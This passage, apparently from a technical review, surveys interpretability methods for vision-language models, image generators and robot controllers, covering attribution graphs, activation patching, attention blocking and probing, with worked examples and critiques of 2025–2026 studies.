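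The researchers used each method to find the image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption for a Flickr30K photograph. A feature's contribution was its activation multiplied by the slope of the word's score along the feature's decoder vector. They summed these contributions at each image position and blanked out the ten patches with the highest totals. In their examples, the transcoder's patches matched the word better, and removing them lowered its probability more. They give no averages over the dataset, so it is unclear how often transcoders do better or by how much.

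Next, they paired photographs with questions that do not need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Blanking out the ten patches that the transcoder ranked highest barely changed the answer. This is weak evidence for the transcoder, because removing any ten patches should make little difference for such questions. Their graphs for these questions are more informative, because they contained few connections between the visual tokens and the answer.

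Damianos and colleagues also tested whether a graph's shape could reveal a hallucination, an answer the picture does not support. They used 150 answers, of which GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A classifier using five measures of the graphs, such as how far apart the connected tokens were, distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.68. The study reports an AUC of 0.55 for random guessing, which should average 0.50, so a test of this size is noisy.

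Labels for individual features are approximate too. In 10,000 samples, only 4 of the 40,960 features per layer were active for just one token, while 51.4% were active for 21 to 100 different tokens. A feature that responds to "car", "van" and "taxi" could still have one clear meaning, but the 45 features that were active for all 2,413 tokens can't represent any particular concept.

### Image generators

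Image generators such as FLUX.1 are composed models that go from text to images. Text encoders turn a prompt into vectors, and a transformer uses these to turn random noise into a picture over several steps. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1's transformer, text and image have separate feed-forward layers and exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained two transcoders for each of the first 16 blocks, one for text and one for images, in a version of FLUX.1 that makes a picture in four steps.

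They traced 20 image features at each step. The text side's share of attribution fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last, and the proportion of edges between text and image fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. Earlier research had found that the prompt matters most at the start, and an intervention supported this. Suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when applied in the first two steps and from none when applied in the last two. A related FLUX model showed the same shift, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a smaller one.

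The graphs also helped with a common failure, in which a request for a white stop sign produces a red one. An image feature for red received positive contributions from text features for "stop sign" and negative ones from features for the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature alone often didn't fix this, so Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three text features and compared ways of choosing them. They tested eight prompts with 30 random starting points each, and an annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

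| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three most distinctive of the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The last two methods did not differ statistically significantly in producing the requested colour. The graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. But on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures by suppressing the associations with red.

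This comparison is stronger evidence than most of the individual circuits in these studies, because the other selection rules used the same number of features. The researchers found their case studies by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, and they kept the graphs that gave them a testable hypothesis.

### Gaps in the graphs

The error terms make the sums exact but don't explain the computation they stand for. For image features in *DifFRACT*, labelled or labellable features accounted for 46% of the traced total after pruning, error terms for 30% and input vectors for 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. Text features were easier to trace, with 84% of the total coming from other features. Errors can accumulate across layers, so a graph may not explain most of a particular score even when the average reconstruction error is small. Yang and colleagues often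 found several near-duplicate features for the same visual content, partly because separate transcoders for each layer can't represent a feature that spans layers.

A graph that holds attention fixed can show that the answer's position took "yellow" from the token covering the car's door, but not why the head attended to the door rather than the road. For errors like those that Veikherman and colleagues corrected by directing more attention to the object, such a graph would show the wrong source but not why the head attended to it.

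The graphs also begin at different places in a composed model.

| Study | Where the tracing begins | Score it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Patch states inside CLIP | Match with a caption |
| Palit and colleagues | Words of the prompt | A probe's score |
| Yang and colleagues | Visual tokens and words | The next word |
| Mazur and colleagues | Text vectors and noisy image patches | One internal feature |

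The attribution graph for Gemma-3-4B stops at the visual tokens, and the attention maps only suggest which parts of the image contributed to them. The encoder mixes information across patches, so a token's position is a rough guide to where its information came from. Similarly, the graphs for FLUX.1 start after the text encoders have processed the prompt.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* demonstrates that transcoders also work inside vision transformers, so one could in principle build a graph for the encoder and join it to the language model's graph at the visual tokens. The connector would need its own linear substitute, and each part would add errors. If features carried 46% of the total in each of two joined graphs, only about 21% would pass through features in both. Before relying on such a graph, a researcher would have to change the states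 it identifies and check that the answer changes as predicted.

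## Changing internal states to test what is used

Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads or the route an attribution graph suggests. Theodoridis and colleagues intervened by steering the driving models, and Veikherman and colleagues by directing attention to an object. More systematic studies copy states between runs, block attention between chosen positions, or delete a property from the hidden states.

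### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a car in two photographs that differ only in that colour, yellow in one and blue in the other. The researcher runs the model on the yellow car (the clean run) and saves the hidden states. In a run on the blue car (the corrupted run), the researcher replaces the state at one layer and position with the saved one, then lets the remaining layers run. If the answer moves from "blue" towards "yellow", the copied state contains something about the colour that the later layers use.

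The restoration score measures how much of the difference between the two runs the patch recovers:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The quantity in the formula could be the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "blue". If it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the restoration is (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The patched value is positive, so "yellow" has the higher logit again. With a patched value of −0.25, the restoration would be 0.15 and the answer would still be "blue". Some studies therefore count flips, where the top answer changes. A patch with this second result on every example would have a flip rate of zero.

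The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose the score for "yellow" is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Copying a alone into the corrupted run restores the full score, but setting a alone to its corrupted value of 0 in the clean run changes nothing, because b is still 1. If the score is min(a, b) instead, the first change restores nothing and the second removes the whole score. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while damaging it in the clean run tests whether the answer needs it.

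In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models whether an object was in a picture, added noise to the visual tokens until the models did no better than guessing, and then restored attention and feed-forward steps from the clean run. On average, restoring a group of steps together had only 0.32 times the effect obtained by adding up the sizes of their separate effects. Some of the shortfall may come from opposite effects cancelling, but it means that single-patch results do not add up as attributions do.

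Restoring the steps that Liu and colleagues call the grounding pathway mostly favoured the right answer when the model had answered correctly, and the wrong answer when it had reported an absent object. The method probably explains much of this reversal, because the clean run of a hallucinating model contains the states that led to the wrong answer. In a further test that did not depend on noise, Liu and colleagues scaled down the steps whose effects were larger during hallucination. This reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

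### Blocking attention and deleting a property

Attention blocking cuts the connection between two sets of positions. The researcher sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and increases the others. If a position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. A drop in accuracy suggests that the connection carried something the model needed. If accuracy stays the same, the model does not need the connection but may still use it when it is available.

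Another method starts from a probe. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues named it amnesic probing, because it makes the model "forget" the property that the probe reads. For a linear probe with weights w, the deletion removes the part of the hidden state h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w · h is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 1) = (1, −1). The weighted sum is now 1 − 1 = 0, as it would be for any other state after the deletion. A new probe might still detect the property from another direction, so the researcher can repeat the process until linear probes fail. The model then continues from the altered states. If its answers stay the same, they did not depend on the property at that layer, at least in a linear form. Because any deletion can do some damage, the researcher also deletes the same number of random directions as a control.

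### States the model never reaches

All of these methods can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a state contains two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 for a yellow car and both 0 for a blue one, and a later unit computes max(0, a − b). The unit outputs 0 for every real photograph. If a patch changes a to 1 and leaves b at 0, the unit outputs 1 and may change the answer. This effect would be real but irrelevant to how the model ordinarily answers.

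Patching between two natural photographs reduces this risk because each copied state is one the model produces without intervention, although the combination of copied and original states can still be abnormal. Noise and zeros are further from what the model normally processes, so results that depend on them need more caution.

### From the image to the answer

Researchers have disagreed about how information gets from the visual tokens to the answer, which makes this a good test of these methods. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention, their results suggested that the last position takes information directly from an object's tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead found that the information passes through the question.

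They used six types of question that LLaVA models nearly always answered correctly, such as whether a door is to the right or left of a bed. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, (p₂ − p₁) / p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities before and after the block.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the last position's attention to the image had little effect. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the question's attention to the image had the largest effects, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in roughly the first four layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types. The early drop came mainly from blocking attention to patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the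 later drop came mainly from blocking attention to patches that covered those objects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens first receive a general representation of the image, then details of the relevant objects, and that the result passes from these tokens to the last position. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding in *What's in the Image?* that the question's tokens carry enough visual information for a model to describe a picture.

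The early drop seems to conflict with Palacios and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B can largely do without the image in its first six layers. But a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, where skipping the image did the most damage in their experiment. The measures also differ, and a 60% drop in the right answer's probability, such as from 0.9 to 0.36, may still leave it the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter model has less of the early flow from patches outside the objects.

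Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that blocking a connection shows what a model could do without it, not what the model normally does. They used patching instead, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. They paired pictures that had different answers to the same question, then copied the states of the question's words at every layer from the run on one picture into the run on the other. The visual tokens and the question's words then carried conflicting information. The table gives the share of answers that followed the copied states.

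| Task | Simple drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |

When the model names an object, the last position apparently reads the visual tokens directly. For relations between objects, the model first moves the visual information into the question's words. Patching one layer at a time showed that this transfer happens in the intermediate layers. After that, changing the visual tokens no longer affected the answer. For a single object's position, the route the information took depended on the picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph often contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. The photograph results for position and relations come only from left-right questions with mirrored images,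 and those for naming come from 61 pairs.

The route also depended on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, the question's words began to carry information about an object's identity. Rewording the question without listing the answers did not have this effect. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the options, which may partly explain why they found the route through the question so consistently. However, they saw a slight direct effect of the image in one type, which includes open questions about where an object is.

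An unused route can remain available as a backup. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise but gave the question's words the states they had with the original picture. Qwen3-VL-4B still named the object correctly for all the drawings and 81.9% of the photographs, although it normally uses the direct route for this task. Blocking the direct route had little effect on accuracy in any of the three tasks, so a researcher who relied on this block alone would conclude that the model does not use that route.

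Blocking attention and patching can give even more different results within one model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the question's attention to the image lowered accuracy on naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the model's score without an image. Yet patching indicated that this model, too, names objects by the direct route. The block may have left the question's words in a state that the last position cannot use. Those words may also carry information that both pictures share, such as the presence of a shape, which patching cannot detect because it is the same in both runs.

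The choice of measure also matters. In the noise experiment, the restoration score for the position of a single shape was only 0.08, although the correct direction always ranked above the other three. The model's most probable word was "center" for 399 of 400 drawings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer without changing the order of the four permitted directions.

### Text tokens in colour questions

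Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, seem to contradict these results. They used recoloured photographs, such as one of a blue banana, and asked for the object's colour. In nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, they replaced the states at one layer with those from a photograph of a yellow banana and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow".

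Replacing all the states at that layer changed 60% to 84% of the answers, and replacing only those of the visual tokens changed 51% to 84%. Replacing only the text tokens' states changed 0% to 2% of the answers, and only the last token's, 0% to 1%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that text tokens contribute no causal information to the answer, but Salazar and colleagues found that text tokens determined most answers about spatial relations.

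| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Salazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Colour of a named object | Identity, position and spatial relations |
| Text positions replaced | Not defined exactly | The question's words, without the last token or formatting tokens |
| Layers replaced | One | Each in turn, and all together |
| Measure | Change to the object's usual colour | Recovered probability, and which source the answer follows |
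| Effect of text tokens | 0% to 2% | 0% to 3.3% for naming, 91.4% to 98.0% for relations |

The two studies agree on similar tasks. Reporting a banana's colour is more like naming an object than comparing two positions, and both studies found that text tokens had almost no effect in such tasks. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also had questions about which of two things is bigger, but they patched only the colour questions. Salazar and colleagues' results suggest text tokens would matter more for the size questions, or if the prompt listed the possible colours, but neither study tested this.

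Patching a single layer also cannot establish the whole route. If the colour moves into the question's words after the patched layer, replacing the visual tokens at that layer changes what moves, but replacing the words there has no effect. A direct route would give the same result. Salazar and colleagues addressed this by testing every layer, and found that for naming, replacing the question's words had no effect at any of them.

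Even in the colour experiment, the visual tokens did not always account for the full effect. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing all the states changed 82 of 100 answers, but replacing only the visual-token states changed 57. Replacing only the text-token states changed none, so this resembles the min(a, b) example, in which neither part is enough without the other. In the three largest models, replacing the visual-token states alone had the full effect.

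The copied states in these patches come from a picture in which the banana really is yellow, so a change to "yellow" shows that the model reads the colour from the visual tokens. It does not show that memory overrides vision, which is what the paper's title suggests. The case for "arbitration failure" rests mainly on probes, which detected the altered colour about equally well in pictures where the model answered correctly and in those where it gave the usual colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would better test whether the states contain the colour itself or something correlated with it.

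They also report that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicts a model's success (with a correlation of 0.847 across seven models), whereas the strength of the encoding does not. But they count an answer as a success when the visible colour has the higher final score, so the gap and the success rate measure nearly the same thing.

### Questions about the usual colour

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite case of the same conflict, in which the picture interferes with what the model knows. They showed five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters a recoloured object and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour such an object usually is. When asked for the usual colour, the models were right 92% to 96% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time with a recoloured one,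 because they often reported the colour they saw.

This is compatible with the results of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. On colour questions, their models also usually followed the image, giving the visible colour a higher final score than the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases. Answering from memory when the question is about the picture is the less common error.

Lietzow and colleagues asked two questions about the same picture and copied the last token's state from one question's run to the other. They found that the choice between the two colours forms over a range of layers starting between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. Information favouring the visible colour took effect at earlier layers than information favouring the usual colour.

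These results qualify Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' claim that patching the last token fails in vision-language models. When they changed the picture, patching failed at the layers they chose. It must work at the final layer of any such model, because the output layer computes the answer from the last token's state alone.

Next, Lietzow and colleagues took the attention heads with the strongest effects, 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads, and set their outputs at the last position to zero. They used only examples in which the model had answered both questions correctly. Zeroing the heads switched 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the picture. Zeroing a head can create an abnormal state, but general damage should have affected both kinds of answer. The difference is therefore good evidence that these heads help the model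 answer from memory when the picture conflicts with it.

Some of the heads appear to control where information comes from, and others appear to add the colour words to the hidden state. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the controlling heads shifted attention between image and text tokens according to the question. In PaliGemma, the difference was in the content of the states they attended to, so a study of attention weights alone could have missed the mechanism.

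### Early states in late layers

Patching can also test how much later layers depend on how earlier layers processed a token. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) asked PaliGemma-3B how many objects were in a photograph. They saved the states from layers 2 to 4 of the model's language part and copied them over the states in layers 15 to 17 of the same run, which are the last three of its 18 layers, numbered from 0.

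Shanbhag and colleagues measured the change in the model's output with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Replacing the visual tokens gave an average divergence of 0.20, whereas replacing the text tokens gave 34.23. They conclude that visual representations change little across the layers, while the model continually refines the text representations and uses the image only in late layers.

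The comparison is uneven, though. The text positions apparently include the last one, where the model produces its answer, and replacing a nearly finished answer with an early state would ruin the output whatever the other text tokens contained. The visual tokens have few attention steps left by layer 15, so replacing them could have little effect even if they had changed a great deal. A small KL divergence therefore shows only that the late layers hardly depend on those changes.

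Suppressing attention heads also gave mixed results. Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the heads that attended most to visual tokens. With 20 heads suppressed, the share of accurate captions, as judged by a second model, fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions about the image rose from 68% to 72% with 5 or 10 heads suppressed and returned to 68% with 20. A head's attention to the image is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it matters for answering a question.

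A model may also use different circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, for images and text even when the task is the same. Lietzow and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues on where these circuits diverge. If a model counts objects in a picture with one circuit and objects in a written list with another, heads that researchers identify with text prompts may be the wrong ones to study for pictures.

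### Instructions to robot controllers

Some robot controllers add an "action expert" to a vision-language model. The model processes camera images and a written instruction, and the action expert uses the result to generate movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested whether the instruction affects the movements in two such systems, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and changed only the instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects not in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

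Both systems reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to a reversed direction. They reacted comparatively little when the wording was more general or named an absent object. A robot should not react to a synonym, but one that makes nearly the same movement when told to pick up something that is not there may be relying on the scene or on the rest of the sentence. With only ten tasks, the scene alone could often indicate what to do.

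Patching every layer for thousands of examples takes many runs, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a faster estimate called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (clean state − corrupted state) · gradient at the corrupted state

One backward pass gives the gradients for all layers, but the estimate based on them assumes that the output changes linearly with the internal state. For example, if y = max(0, u − 1), changing u from 0 to 3 raises y by 2, but the gradient at u = 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. The estimate matched real patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so it needs to be checked on each composed model.

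In GR00T N1.7, the instruction had its main effect in early, regularly spaced cross-attention layers, which match the layers where the action expert can attend to the words. In π0.5, which shares attention between the language model and the action expert, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The systems also differ in other ways, so Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and architecture as a hypothesis.

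Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects in GR00T N1.7, although it changed the overall geometry of the internal states comparatively little. A measure of how much the states differ would have underestimated its importance. The experiments compared each movement with the original demonstration, so they show whether and where language affects the movement, not whether the robot interprets the instruction correctly.

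### Probes and patches compared

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing and patching for the number of objects in an image. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on an empty background, which it did without error. Each object filled whole patches of the image. At each layer, they trained linear probes to read the count from either a randomly chosen object patch or the class token, which the model uses to produce its answer.

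They also patched between pictures with different counts. In the main example, one picture contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. Copying B's state into the empty place in the second picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's state had the same effect, although A was present in both pictures. So by those layers, A's state contained something about the rest of the image.

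| Position | Measure | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Probe for the count | Weak but improving | Over 90% |
| Object patch | Effect of patching A | Changes the count | None |
| Class token | Probe for the count | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Class token | Effect of patching | None | Changes the count |

A probe would therefore have pointed to the class token in the middle layers, where replacing it had no effect, and to the object patches in the final layers, where they no longer affected the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still adding information from the object patches to the class token. Suppose the class token holds one unit of evidence for a count of 2 and later layers add three more from the patches. Replacing the class token early changes only one of the four units, which may not be enough to change the answer.

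There is a simpler explanation for why the object patches have no effect, at least at the very end. No attention step remains to pass on what they contain, as is also true of a language model's visual tokens after the last layer.

The opposite case, a strong effect with a weak probe, is more surprising. The object patches in the middle layers may carry only a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, which would be enough to change the answer from 1 to 2 but not to identify an exact count. Tests with more objects support this. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's state from a picture with three objects into one where only the rectangle remained, the answer rose from 1 to 2 at some layers but never reached 3. A probe for the exact count can therefore perform poorly even when the model uses a cruder signal from the same patch. It could also perform poorly if the information were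 spread across several patches, since each probe read only one.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, made a similar comparison in text, using tiny models and a task with a known solution. The models learned to close nested brackets in the right order. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". Probes could recover the depth (the number of brackets still open) and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. The models could solve the task by attending from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it matches.

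Deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task, although the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting a few distance directions had almost no effect, and less than deleting the same number of random directions. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the matching bracket, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random connection. Activation patching gave no recovery before the second layer's attention step and full recovery after it.

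Depth and distance still play a part. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the same directions help determine where the attention goes. Deleting the directions from the hidden states had not revealed this contribution, so a negative result from one kind of intervention does not prove that the model ignores a property. The models had only two layers with one attention head each, and retrieving a single bracket favours a single strong connection. A task that combines many pieces of information might show a smaller gap between probes and interventions.

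In larger multimodal models, the pattern across layers can differ in either direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish 250 navigation problems from 250 logic problems in text. In Chameleon-7B, the probes worked about equally well at every layer, which is not surprising because the two kinds of problem use different words. The effect of intervening, however, was concentrated around layer 5. A narrower probe, which read only the direction used in the intervention, pointed to layers 0 to 15 rather than to layer 5 specifically.

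In another model, BAGEL, the information could be decoded mainly in certain layers, but changing the states along the one direction tested had no effect. The model may still use the information in those layers along other directions, which this intervention would not change.
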